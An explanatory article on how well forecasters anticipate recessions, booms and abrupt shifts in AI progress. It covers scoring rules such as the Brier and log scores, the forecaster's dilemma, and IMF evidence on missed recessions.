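# How well experts forecast abrupt turning points in AI progress and the economy

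## What is a turning point, and who tries to forecast one?

A turning point is the moment when a quantity changes direction or its rate of change shifts lastingly. Economic forecasters predict quantities such as output, employment and prices months or years ahead. Governments use these predictions to plan budgets, and firms use them to plan hiring and investment. More recently, researchers have begun to collect predictions about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do by a given year and how that will affect the economy. In most years the near future resembles the recent past, so forecasters can do tolerably well by assuming the recent past will continue, but that assumption fails at turning points.

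The best documented turning points are those of the US economy, which are dated by a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a peak as the month in which a range of indicators, including employment, incomes, sales and industrial production, reach their highest level before a significant decline. A trough is the month in which activity hits a low point and starts a sustained rise. The period from peak to trough is a recession, and the rest is expansion, which the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* describes as the economy's normal state. Because the committee goes by the direction of activity rather than its level, it counts the years after the trough of June 2009 as expansion, even though payroll employment did not pass its old peak until May 2014.

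### Three shapes, and a trend that resembles them

A change of direction is only one kind of turning point. Each invented series below has eight readings, four months apart, and in the first three rows something changes after the fifth reading. The last column gives the eighth reading predicted from the first five by trend extrapolation, which assumes that a quantity keeps growing at its recent rate.

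| Shape | Eight successive readings | Extrapolated eighth reading |
|---|---|---|
| Change of direction | 100, 101, 102, 103, 104, 102, 100, 98 | 107 |
| Trend break | 10, 14, 20, 28, 40, 80, 160, 320 | 113 |
| Jump | 100, 102, 104, 106, 108, 128, 130, 132 | 114 |
| Fast, steady trend | 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 640 | 640 |

The change of direction is a small-scale recession, in which growth turns to contraction. The trend break is a lasting change in the rate at which a quantity grows. Here the doubling time shortens from eight months to four, while the direction stays the same. A forecaster who misses it falls further behind with every reading, and by the eighth the true value is almost three times the extrapolated one. The jump is a one-off step in level, after which the old pace resumes. It stretches the definition of a turning point a little, since neither direction nor speed changes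 for good, but it belongs here because a forecaster who misses it stays wrong by the same 18 points for as long as the series runs.

The fast, steady trend contains no turning point, because every reading doubles the one before and extrapolation predicts the eighth exactly. It looks like an explosion on an ordinary chart because its last step adds 320, more than all the earlier steps together. The trend break ends up growing at the same rate, and only the history distinguishes the two. Fast growth alone is therefore not evidence that a turning point has occurred.

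The shapes are also hard to tell apart while they are happening. Someone who has seen the trend-break series only up to its sixth reading, 80, cannot know whether it is a jump, in which case the next reading will be about 113, or a break, in which case it will be 160. Real data are noisy, so even the next reading may not show which it is.

This is why the NBER committee waits until it is confident before it announces a peak or trough. Its announcements have come between four and 21 months after the event. It announced the December 2007 peak, for example, on December 1, 2008. Part of what people call forecasting a recession is therefore recognising one that has already begun.

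The number of turning points to forecast also depends on how they are defined. The press often defines a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling gross domestic product (GDP, the total output of an economy). NBER weighs a decline's depth, duration and spread across the economy, so it counts 2001 as a recession even though GDP did not fall for two consecutive quarters. Loungani and Trehan (2002), in *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn*, use a coarser rule that counts any year of falling inflation-adjusted GDP as a recession. Researchers can apply this rule to dozens of countries at once, which helps because one country has too few recessions for statistical analysis.

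An event's base rate is how often it happens in comparable cases. The NBER committee has dated six peaks since its creation in 1978, each in a different calendar year, so about one year in eight has had a peak. A forecaster with no other information should put the chance of a peak next year at 12 or 13%. AI has no equivalent committee and no agreed list of past turning points, so anyone who offers a base rate for a jump in AI capability must first decide what counts as one.

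### What a forecast can look like

Forecasts can be numbers, probabilities, dates or conditional statements, and different kinds can seem to disagree when they do not. In the *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia polled 32 forecasters. Their median forecast for the third quarter of 2027 was that GDP would grow at an annual rate of 2.2%, but on average they gave a 20.8% probability that GDP would fall that quarter. Both can be sensible, because the median describes the middle of what the forecasters think might happen, and the probability describes a part of the range that the median leaves out. If GDP does fall that quarter, a critic who looks only at the median will call the forecast a complete miss, even though the panel gave a fall about one chance in five.

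Panelists also spread probabilities over ranges of growth, 11 of them in that survey, which gives a fuller picture than either figure.

Forecasts about AI are often dates. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate was that AI will outperform humans at all tasks by 2047. Nobody can judge such a forecast until much of the time has passed.

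A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if something else happens first. Karger and colleagues described three scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant; in the moderate one, it can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days; in the rapid one, it surpasses humans in most cognitive and physical tasks. They then asked for economic forecasts under each scenario, the probability of each scenario, and an unconditional forecast that took everything into account. The median economist expected annual growth of 3.3% up to 2030 in the rapid scenario and 2.5% unconditionally. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance.

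Unconditional expected growth is the average of expected growth in each scenario, weighted by the scenario's probability. If growth were 2.5% in the slow and moderate scenarios, expected growth overall would be 0.86 × 2.5 + 0.14 × 3.3, or about 2.6%. A forecaster can therefore predict growth close to trend while believing that a sharp acceleration is possible, but not while believing that one is likely. Medians do not follow the averaging rule exactly, but the conclusion still holds.

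### Lead time

Lead time is how far ahead of the outcome a forecaster commits to a prediction, and accuracy claims mean little without it. Loungani and Trehan look at predictions of a single year's growth made at four points: April and October of the year before, then April and October of the year itself. By the last of these, forecasters already have data for about half the year. A recession call then may still be useful because official confirmation comes so late, but a government that wanted to soften the downturn needed the call 18 months earlier.

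In the Philadelphia survey for the third quarter of 2026, the panel put the risk of falling GDP at 13.3% for that quarter, 20.0% for the next, and between 20.8% and 22.0% for the three after that. The figures hardly differ beyond one quarter ahead, which suggests that forecasters knew little that would distinguish one distant quarter from another. Three months earlier, the panel had put the risk for the third quarter at 25.1%, so news can also change a probability quickly at short range. The November survey again showed continued growth and a low probability of a fall (Chinn, 2026, *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth*).

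### Who makes the forecasts

The Survey of Professional Forecasters is the main long-running record of forecasts for the United States. It began in 1968, and the Philadelphia Fed took it over in 1990. The Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the panelists as people who produce projections as part of their jobs and have long track records in the field. Those it thanks by name work at banks, consultancies, universities and a few trade associations. Each quarter, panelists get a questionnaire on the day the government publishes its first GDP estimate and have about ten days to return it. The Fed asks panelists for the probability that GDP will fall in each of five quarters, not the probability of a recession. The figure for the quarter after the survey is called the Anxious Index. *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Croushore and Stark, 2019) explains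 that answers are anonymous because research suggests some forecasters make extreme predictions to attract publicity when their names are attached.

A consensus forecast is the average of many professional forecasters' predictions for the same quantity. The usual international source is Consensus Economics, a company that has polled economists every month since 1989 and now draws on more than 1,000 of them. They work at consultancies, banks, investment firms, universities and a few manufacturers, according to LSEG's *Economic Data*, a distributor's description of the product. The monthly polls cover the current year and the next, and quarterly polls reach up to ten years ahead. Loungani and Trehan use this company's consensus forecasts.

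Official bodies such as central banks, finance ministries and budget offices also publish forecasts. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and monitors their economies, issues its *World Economic Outlook* each April and October, with shorter updates in January and July. According to the IMF's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), separate teams forecast each country, then staff add up the results, return the totals to the teams, and repeat the process until the figures settle.

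Unlike these professional forecasters, a domain expert works on the subject being forecast, as an economist who studies growth or an engineer who builds AI systems does, and may never have made a forecast that anyone checked. Karger and colleagues recruited domain experts from lists of publications, conference speakers, staff of companies behind leading AI models, and US think tanks. They contacted 4,866 experts and, after removing some who did not meet their criteria, were left with 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals and 25 AI policy professionals. The survey took eight hours on average, so the few who finished it were probably unusually interested in the subject. The economists who took part were also younger and more often European than those invited, and the researchers used weighting to correct for this.

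Superforecasters, by contrast, are generalists chosen only for their forecasting accuracy. The term comes from a forecasting tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency, ran in the 2010s. Most superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of the tournament. Others earned the title through strong results on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. Their record is in geopolitics, and it is unclear whether it carries over to AI or productivity. Karger and colleagues collected answers from 38 superforecasters and, for comparison, from 401 members of the general public recruited online. If experts do no better than the public, their expertise is not helping them forecast.

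On forecasting platforms such as Good Judgment Open, anyone can post predictions on questions with fixed rules for deciding the answer, and change them as news arrives. In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a rough probability. Platforms update daily and surveys quarterly, but platforms do not select their participants.

### Why forecasts are pooled

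Almost every forecast in this field is an average or a median of many people's answers. The usual reason, given by Consensus Economics, is that pooling reduces reliance on any one institution's assumptions or model. There is also a mathematical reason to average. The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance (their spread around the average). Because variance is never negative, the average forecast's squared error is never larger than the individuals' average squared error.

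Suppose growth turns out to be 2% and three forecasters predicted 1%, 2.5% and 4%. Their squared errors average 1.75 and the spread is 1.5, so the pooled forecast of 2.5% has a squared error of 0.25. Now suppose the economy shrinks by 1% and the three predicted 2%, 2.5% and 3%. Their squared errors average about 12.4 and the spread is under 0.2, so the pooled forecast still has a squared error of 12.25. Pooling cancels out errors in different directions, but it doesn't reduce an error that all the forecasters share, which is the kind to worry about at a turning point.

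A group's forecast also depends on how the individual forecasts are combined. If three of 32 forecasters predict a contraction of 2% and the other 29 predict growth of 2.5%, the mean falls to about 2.1% while the median stays at 2.5%. The median keeps a few eccentric forecasts from skewing the result, but it also gives no sign of the three forecasters who may have noticed a real risk. Karger and colleagues use the median for their main results, but they also average the forecasters' full probability distributions, which shows the disagreement.

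### Two claims to test

Loungani and Trehan argue that experts miss the onset of recessions, though they think recoveries are much easier to predict. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018), an IMF working paper, extends this claim to strong booms, so excessive optimism is not the only problem. A fair test of forecasters has to count false alarms, events they forecast that did not happen, as well as the hit rate, the share of events they forecast in advance. Someone who predicts a peak every year will catch all of them but, at the US base rate, will be wrong about seven times for each success.

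The other claim is that forecasts about AI show the same weakness. This is hard to test because it assumes that AI has had turning points to miss. Suppose a series goes from 160 to 320, and a forecaster predicts 400 next when the answer is 640. That is a large error, but if the series had been doubling all along, the mistake was doubting that the trend would continue, which needs a different remedy from failing to see a break.

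## How is a forecast of a rare, abrupt event scored?

Scoring a recession forecast means comparing the stated probability with whether a recession occurred. Suppose four forecasters each publish, every year for 100 years, the probability of a recession in the coming year, and 12 of those years have one. The optimist always says 0%, the base-rate forecaster 12%, and the alarmist 100%. The analyst says 50% in 20 of the years, 8 of which have recessions, and 5% in the other 80, which include the remaining 4. Only the analyst's forecasts give any information about when recessions are more likely.

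### Hits, false alarms and calibration

To count hits and false alarms, someone has to choose a cut-off above which a probability counts as a warning. If the cut-off is 30%, the analyst has issued 20 warnings. Two ratios describe them:

hit rate = events with a warning ÷ all events

false-alarm rate = non-events with a warning ÷ all non-events

She correctly warned of 8 of the 12 events, a hit rate of 67%. She also gave false warnings in 12 of the 88 quiet years, a false-alarm rate of 14%. But 12 of her 20 warnings were wrong, or 60%. Some writers call this second figure the false-alarm rate, so it helps to check the denominator. The two figures are far apart when an event is rare because even a low rate of false warnings produces many of them over so many quiet years.

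Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The analyst gave 80 years a 5% chance of recession, and 4 of them had one, exactly 5%. She gave the other 20 years a 50% chance, and 8 had one, so she should have said 40%. The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated because he said 12% every year and 12% of years had a recession, but his forecasts don't distinguish riskier years from safer ones.

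### The Brier score

The Brier score covers both qualities in one number. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives the formula:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of forecasts. A lower score is better. The score is strictly proper, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability.

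The optimist's squared error is 1 in each of the 12 recession years and 0 in the rest, so he scores 0.120. The base-rate forecaster scores 0.12 × 0.88² + 0.88 × 0.12², or 0.106. The analyst's 20 forecasts of 50% add 0.25 each, for 5.00. Her four missed recessions add 0.95² each, for 3.61, and the remaining 76 years add 0.19 altogether. Her total is 8.80, which divided by 100 years gives a score of 0.088.

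The forecaster flagged two thirds of the recessions in a century in advance, but her score is less than 0.018 better than that of someone who knows only how often recessions happen on average.

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, splits the score into parts that show where the lead comes from:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency of the event. Here it is 0.1056, and no forecaster can change it. Resolution measures how far the event's frequency in each of a forecaster's groups of years lies from f. The analyst's is 0.2 × (0.40 − 0.12)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.12)², or 0.0196. Reliability, despite its name, is the penalty for poor calibration, and hers is 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.40)², or 0.002. If she had said 40% instead of 50% in her warning years, she would have scored 0.086. Even though recessions were eight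 times as frequent in her warning years as in the others, her resolution offsets less than a fifth of the uncertainty.

Reasonable forecasts of a rare event usually differ little in their average scores, because the penalty depends on the squared gap between probabilities and most reasonable probabilities for such an event are close to zero and therefore close to each other. Hoessly shows that overstating or understating a probability by 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the average penalty, whatever the true probability is.

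For the same reason, a low Brier score can be less impressive than it looks. If an event happens once in 100 years, a forecaster who says 1% every year scores 0.0099 on average. Hoessly warns against comparing scores across sets of events with different frequencies. Scales also differ between studies. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) uses a variant that runs from 0 to 2, on which the analyst's 0.088 would be 0.176.

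Researchers often convert the score into a skill score, as *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) does for weather:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ base-rate forecaster's Brier score)

The base-rate forecaster has a skill of 0 by definition, the analyst 0.17 and the optimist −0.14. A good forecaster can have a skill near zero. If every year carried the same 12% risk, someone who knew that risk exactly would have no skill on this measure.

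### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score looks only at the probability given to what actually happened. With the sign arranged so that lower is better, it is:

log score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Suppose one forecaster gave 2% and another 9% to an event that then happened. Their Brier scores are 0.98² and 0.91², or 0.960 and 0.828. Both are poor scores, and the gap between them looks small. Their log scores are 3.91 and 2.41. The gap of 1.50 is the natural logarithm of 4.5, because 9% is 4.5 times 2%. The gap in log scores depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, whereas the gap in Brier scores depends mainly on the difference between them.

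For rare events, the ratio between probabilities is often what matters in practice, since a fair insurance premium for a 9% risk is 4.5 times that for a 2% risk. MacKay's formulas imply that the log score penalizes the same small error in a probability about 13 times as much when the true value is 2% as when it is 50%, while the Brier score penalizes it equally in both cases.

A single event can't show which of the two forecasters was right, though. If it had not happened, the 2% forecaster would have scored better under either rule.

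In the 100-year example, the log score gives the analyst only a slightly larger advantage than the Brier score does. The base-rate forecaster averages 0.367 and the analyst 0.297, an improvement of 19%, compared with 17% under the Brier score. The optimist's score is infinite because he gave 0% to things that happened. MacKay defends this penalty with the example of a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and can't keep playing.

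Organisers sometimes cap penalties to avoid infinite ones, but *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, shows that a cap weakens the incentive to be honest. Suppose the score treats every probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.05% then scores better on average by saying 0%. Her penalty is the same if the event happens, and her score is slightly better if it doesn't.

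Both rules are in wide use. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the public forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, another such platform, uses the log score. MacKay also describes a rule for events such as earthquakes, where an event and a non-event should be treated differently. The forecaster gives up a share of her pay equal to the probability she states, and if an earthquake happens she also loses the logarithmic penalty. Raising her forecast from one in a million to one in ten would cost her about a tenth of her pay in a year without an earthquake, but would cut the penalty from 13.8 to 2.3 if one happened.

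### The forecaster's dilemma

After a crash or a recession, people look for those who saw it coming. The table shows what this does to the four forecasters.

| Forecaster | Brier score, all 100 years | Brier score, the 12 recession years only | Log score, all 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist (always 0%) | 0.120 | 1.000 | infinite |
| Base-rate forecaster (always 12%) | 0.106 | 0.774 | 0.367 |
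| Analyst (50% or 5%) | 0.088 | 0.468 | 0.297 |
| Alarmist (always 100%) | 0.880 | 0.000 | infinite |

A forecaster who always predicts a recession looks perfect if judged only on recessions. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named this problem and showed that it also affects much less crude forecasts.

In a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part, with an overall standard deviation of 1. The best possible forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it. The "extremist" knew it too, but always added 2.5. The best forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 overall, compared with 6.96 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 compared with 2.12. Those outcomes averaged about 2.1, and only about a third of that was predictable,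 so the best forecaster fell short by about 1.4 on average and the extremist overshot by about 1.1.

The same reversal appears in real economic data. Lerch and colleagues compared statistical models of US GDP growth from 1985 to mid-2011 using the continuous ranked probability score, which applies the Brier score to the question "will growth be at or below z?" for every possible z and adds up the results. Lower scores are better. One model assumed constant volatility, and another let volatility and its other parameters drift. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the drifting model scored better over the whole period (0.292 against 0.330). But in the roughly one in ten quarters when growth was below 0.1%, the constant model scored slightly better one quarter ahead and much better four quarters ahead (0.870 against 0.970). The constant model generally gave wider ranges, which probably helped in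 extreme quarters.

More oddly, all four models tested seemed to predict inflation a year ahead better than inflation in the current quarter when scored on the extreme quarters.

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that an accurate forecast of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment, because the people most likely to make one are those who make extreme forecasts all the time. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes their evidence from three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the *Wall Street Journal*. The experts who had a big success by going against the crowd were the worst forecasters over the long run.

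The dilemma arises when outcomes are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the predictable part of their simulated outcomes large enough, the best forecaster also scored best on the extreme cases. Economic growth a year ahead is probably not that predictable.

Sorting cases by the forecast avoids the trap. It is fair to test a forecaster's calibration by checking how often a recession followed when she said 50%. Checking what she said before recessions is fair only alongside what she said before the quiet years. Lerch and colleagues also tried proper scores that put extra weight on the extremes, and these mostly restored the correct ranking of forecasts. However, the weighted scores added little statistical power, and when a sample contains few or no extreme cases, they favour whoever gave the extremes the least probability.

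### Why the best single number is usually positive

Many economic forecasts are single numbers, which makes it harder to see what the forecaster believed. Suppose an economist expects growth of 2.5% if there is no recession and −2% if there is one, and puts the chance of a recession at 12%. She minimizes her expected squared error by forecasting the mean, 1.96%, and her expected absolute error by forecasting the median, 2.5%. Forecasting −2% would give her an expected squared error of 17.8, compared with 2.1 for the mean.

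With these numbers, the mean turns negative only once the chance of a recession passes 56%, and the analyst never put it above 50%. If she had published the mean each year, she would have predicted growth of about 2.3% in her 80 calm years and 0.25% in her 20 warning years. Judged only by whether she forecast negative growth, she would have missed all 12 recessions, although her forecast was about two percentage points lower than usual before 8 of them. If she had published the median, even that drop could have disappeared.

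Counts of the recessions that consensus forecasts missed show that forecasters seldom thought a recession more likely than not, but they are little help in judging whether forecasters had any warning. A better test of single-number growth forecasts is whether they fall before recessions and hold steady otherwise.

### Comparison with simple rules

An average error means little unless it is compared with the error of a forecast made without expertise. Two simple benchmarks are trend extrapolation and the no-change forecast, which predicts that a quantity will stay the same.

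*The Record and Improvability of Economic Forecasting* (Zarnowitz, 1992) compares professionals' annual US forecasts with simple rules. For growth in real output, the rule was the average of the previous four years. From 1969 to 1976 the professionals missed by 1.2 percentage points on average and the rule by 3.6. From 1959 to 1967 the gap was smaller, 1.2 against 1.7. For inflation, the rule was to repeat the previous year's rate. From 1959 to 1967 it beat the professionals, missing by 0.3 points on average against their 0.6.

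The choice of baseline matters as much as the comparison itself. If a series doubles from 320 to 640, a no-change forecast is off by 320, and any forecast between 320 and 960 beats it. Trend extrapolation is a harder baseline to beat for AI capabilities, because the measures have been growing fast. A forecaster gains on it by correctly predicting a break in the trend and loses to it by predicting breaks that don't happen.

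Zarnowitz also found that, between 1971 and early 1985, forecasts of real growth a year ahead missed by an average of 1.2 points in quarters of expansion and 3.0 points in quarters of contraction. Almost all of the error in contractions came from predicting too much growth. Some of the gap between expansions and contractions would exist even for the best possible forecaster, because the comparison sorts cases by outcome, which is also what misleads in the forecaster's dilemma. The economist who sensibly predicted 1.96% would miss by about half a point in a normal year and by four points in a recession.

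### Separating discrimination from calibration

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases in which the event happens. Statisticians measure it with the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off for a warning. A forecaster with no discrimination gets a diagonal line, on which the two rates are equal. The area under the curve is 0.5 for such a forecaster and 1 for a perfect one. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen recession year received a higher probability than a randomly chosen quiet year, with ties counting half.

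The area under the curve is 0.77 for the analyst and 0.5 for the base-rate forecaster, so her advantage is easier to see here than in the Brier score. But the curve doesn't measure calibration. If she had said 90% where she said 50%, and 60% where she said 5%, her curve would be the same and her Brier score would be 0.378, far worse than the optimist's.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, drew approximate curves for forecasters in the US intelligence agency tournament that produced the first superforecasters. To catch half of the events, superforecasters had a false-alarm rate of 16% and regular forecasters had a rate of 31%. To catch 84%, the rates rose to 50% and 67%. When events are rare, even these superforecaster rates can produce more false alarms than correct ones. In the 100-year example, a forecaster with the superforecasters' curve could catch 10 of the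 12 recessions with 44 false alarms, or 6 of them with 14. The tournament's questions were mostly about events with a probability between 10% and 90%, so the curve may be lower for rarer ones.

Two forecasters' curves can also cross, in which case neither forecaster is better throughout. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) compares experts with non-experts on nuclear proliferation and on changes to national borders. The experts' curve was higher throughout on proliferation. On borders, the curves crossed in at least two of the comparisons, so the better group depended on how many false alarms a government would tolerate.

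### Few events, and events that come together

The analyst's lead over the base-rate forecaster was 0.0176 per year. The usual check on such a lead, the Diebold–Mariano test, divides the average difference between two forecasters' scores by its standard error. Here the standard error is about 0.017, so the lead is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. If the pattern held, it would take around 375 years for the lead to reach two standard errors, the conventional minimum.

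Real forecasting records are too short to measure a hit rate precisely. A forecaster who caught three of six US business-cycle peaks dated by the NBER has an observed hit rate of 50%. But a forecaster with a true hit rate of 25% would have about a one-in-six chance of catching three or more, and one with a true rate of 75% would have the same chance of catching three or fewer. Zarnowitz noted that few individual forecasters had been active for long, and that many had only isolated hits or misses that could be due to chance.

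Forecasters can also look skilled by chance. If 32 forecasters each predicted a peak at random in one year out of eight, about four of them would have predicted any given peak, and the probability that none did would be around 1%.

Scoring forecasts on ordinary questions also requires a large sample. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) describes a tournament of 100 questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 5% to 95%. A player who knows every true probability has an expected total Brier score of 16.75, but luck alone typically moves the total by about 1.8.

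Contests that score few questions and reward first place also distort forecasts. MacKay notes that players in second or third place near the end of a contest have a reason to exaggerate, since an honest forecast will probably leave them where they are. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) models a version of this tactic, in which skilled forecasters take their forecast closest to 50% and change it to 0% or 100% at random.

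Adding countries or quarters to the sample helps less than it appears to, because the events are correlated. If a financial crisis pushes 40 countries into recession in the same year, a forecaster who missed it has made closer to one mistake than 40. When every pair of n cases has the same correlation r, their average carries as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent cases. For 40 countries and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two independent cases. AI benchmarks are also correlated if one new model raises the scores on many of them at once. Forecasts made four quarters ahead overlap as well, so one surprise causes errors in several consecutive forecasts.

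Lerch and colleagues point out that standard measures built on hits and false alarms shrink towards trivial values as events get rarer. Statisticians have proposed replacements, such as the extremal dependence index, but these must still be calculated from the same few events.

### Does a yes/no question hide the size of the event?

In a yes/no forecast, a recession that cuts output by 0.3% and one that cuts it by 4% both count as a yes. Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, argued that most real exposures vary in size and that yes/no predictions capture them poorly. Nassim Nicholas Taleb is a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, and Philip Tetlock is a psychologist who helped run the superforecasting research. They later fell out over the argument's implications.

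Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who believed the market would probably rise but had bet that it would fall. These positions are consistent if, for example, he saw an 80% chance of a 1% rise and a 20% chance of a 10% fall, because he would then expect to lose 1.2% on average by holding shares. A score based only on whether the market rose or fell would leave out the size of the possible moves, which mattered more to his bet.

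Taleb then shows how much the yes/no version can leave out. For harms whose extremes thin out quickly, such as those that follow a bell curve, multiplying a high threshold K, such as a number of deaths, by the probability of exceeding it gives roughly the expected harm from events beyond K. For many other harms, the probability of exceeding K falls only as K to the power −α, and the expected harm is α ÷ (α − 1) times that product. This factor is 1.5 when α is 3 and 7.7 when α is 1.15. Two forecasters could have identical Brier scores on the yes/no question but very different estimates of the expected damage.

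Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that their tournaments were not designed to measure extreme risks. The sponsors wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and chose ones that were neither hopeless nor trivial to forecast. On more than 400 of these questions, the superforecasting programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, its control group and a prediction market of intelligence analysts. The three researchers also argued that nobody can guard against every conceivable disaster, so anyone who ranks dangers is making probability judgments and might as well make them carefully. They conceded that the benefits of their methods probably shrink towards zero as events get rarer. For extreme risks, they recommended asking for whole probability distributions and scoring them with rules such as the logarithmic score.

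Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, rejected the idea that the two approaches complement each other. They wrote the expected harm beyond a threshold as a sum:

expected harm above K = K × P(X > K) + the integral of P(X > x) over all x above K

A tournament measures the first term, but the second can be much larger. The two can move in opposite directions when events beyond the threshold become rarer but more severe. They also asked what practical difference it would make to refine the probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%.

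Taleb's mathematics is sound, but how much it matters depends on the quantity being forecast. Taleb, Richman and colleagues put the tail exponent α of wars and pandemics below 1, which means the average harm is not finite. Annual growth in a rich country has a much narrower range, and output rarely falls by more than a tenth in peacetime. A yes/no score therefore loses less information for recessions, and the Philadelphia Fed's panelists recover some of it by assigning probabilities to ranges of growth. The continuous ranked probability score can then be used to assess the whole distribution, though it is still a poor guide to the far tail because there are too few cases.

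The South China Sea example also favors Taleb's side, because moving from 15% to 17% raises the expected loss by only about an eighth. Tetlock and colleagues asked what a prudent president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. That shift would matter a great deal, but superforecasters had no record on events that rare. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had tested their selection and training methods on such risks, and said that a series of studies with superforecasters and domain experts was about to begin.

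## How often have economists seen recessions coming?

Economists have forecast very few recessions a year ahead. The largest count is in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, which covers 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It uses the consensus and IMF growth forecasts for each country and year, taken at the same four dates that Loungani and Trehan used. It counts any forecast below zero as a recession call and, like them, treats any year of falling output as a recession. By that definition, 153 of the 1,306 country-years, or 12%, were recessions. The definition leaves out the US recession of 2001, for example, because output still rose over that year as a whole.

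### The record in 63 countries

The table shows the counts for the consensus forecast as rates. The last column is actual growth minus forecast growth in recession years, so a negative figure means forecasters overestimated growth.

| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast (of 153) | Hit rate | False alarms (of 1,153) | False-alarm rate | Recession calls that were right | Average error in recession years (points) |
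|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 5 | 3% | 8 | 0.7% | 38% | −5.9 |
| October, year before | 14 | 9% | 18 | 1.6% | 44% | −4.8 |
| April, same year | 84 | 55% | 27 | 2.3% | 76% | −2.0 |
| October, same year | 118 | 77% | 33 | 2.9% | 78% | −0.4 |

The consensus caught more than half of the recessions only once the recession year had begun. Even in October of that year it still showed growth in 35 cases that ended in contraction. (When the three economists split the sample by period, the misses for October of the year before add up to 142 instead of 139, which would lower that hit rate to 7%.)

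The early errors were also large. In April of the year before a recession, forecasters expected growth of about 3% on average, and output then fell by nearly 3%. They overestimated growth by 4.7 points in advanced economies and 7.4 in emerging ones. The few false alarms at that date were also far off, since the eight countries concerned grew 3.4 points faster than the consensus forecast.

Going by the paper's list, 47 of the 153 recession years came straight after another recession year in the same country, so they were not separate turning points. In Greece, for example, output fell every year from 2008 to 2013. Forty of the 153 recession years were in 2009, so one shared mistake accounts for about a quarter of the misses.

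In April of the year before, the consensus missed all 70 of the recession years before 2008 and predicted five of the 83 from 2008 onward. Forecasters may have improved, but in some of the later cases they were probably predicting that a slump would continue. *There will be growth in the spring* (Ahir and Loungani, 2014) used the same monthly polls and found that forecasters had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008 and 2009 by September of the year before. In September 2009, forecasters predicted recessions in eight countries for 2010 and were right about three. The IMF paper lists three countries whose economies shrank in 2010 (Greece, Romania and Venezuela), and all three had already shrunk in 2009.

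The IMF's forecasters did about as well as the private sector. In April of the year before the recession, they predicted 6 of the 153 recessions, with 14 false alarms. By October of the recession year, they predicted 113, with 27 false alarms. Across all years, the correlation between the IMF's errors and those of the private-sector consensus was above 0.9. The consensus was slightly more accurate. In forecasts made in October of the year before, it was more accurate than the IMF for 47 of the 63 countries, though the difference was significant for only 14.

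Central bankers have missed the same turning points. Ahir and Loungani quote Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, as saying in March 2007 that the damage from subprime mortgages seemed "likely to be contained". His predecessor Alan Greenspan told colleagues in late August 1990, a month into a recession, that people who thought one had begun were "reasonably certain to be wrong".

The pattern of forecasts hardly changed when the three economists left out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, so those crises don't explain the forecasting record. Forecasters seem to get a little more warning when a recession comes with a banking crisis. According to Ahir and Loungani, they began cutting their forecasts earlier before such recessions in advanced economies between 1989 and 2008, but they were still far too optimistic at the end of the year.

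Forecasters miss booms too. The IMF paper counts 175 boom years, in which a country's growth was more than one standard deviation above its own average. Forecasts for these years started near the usual level and began to rise around the middle of the year before. In December of the boom year they were still about 1.5 percentage points too low, whereas forecasts for recession years had almost reached the actual figures by then. Part of the shortfall for booms may come from data revisions, since a year is more likely to qualify as a boom if statisticians later raise its growth figure.

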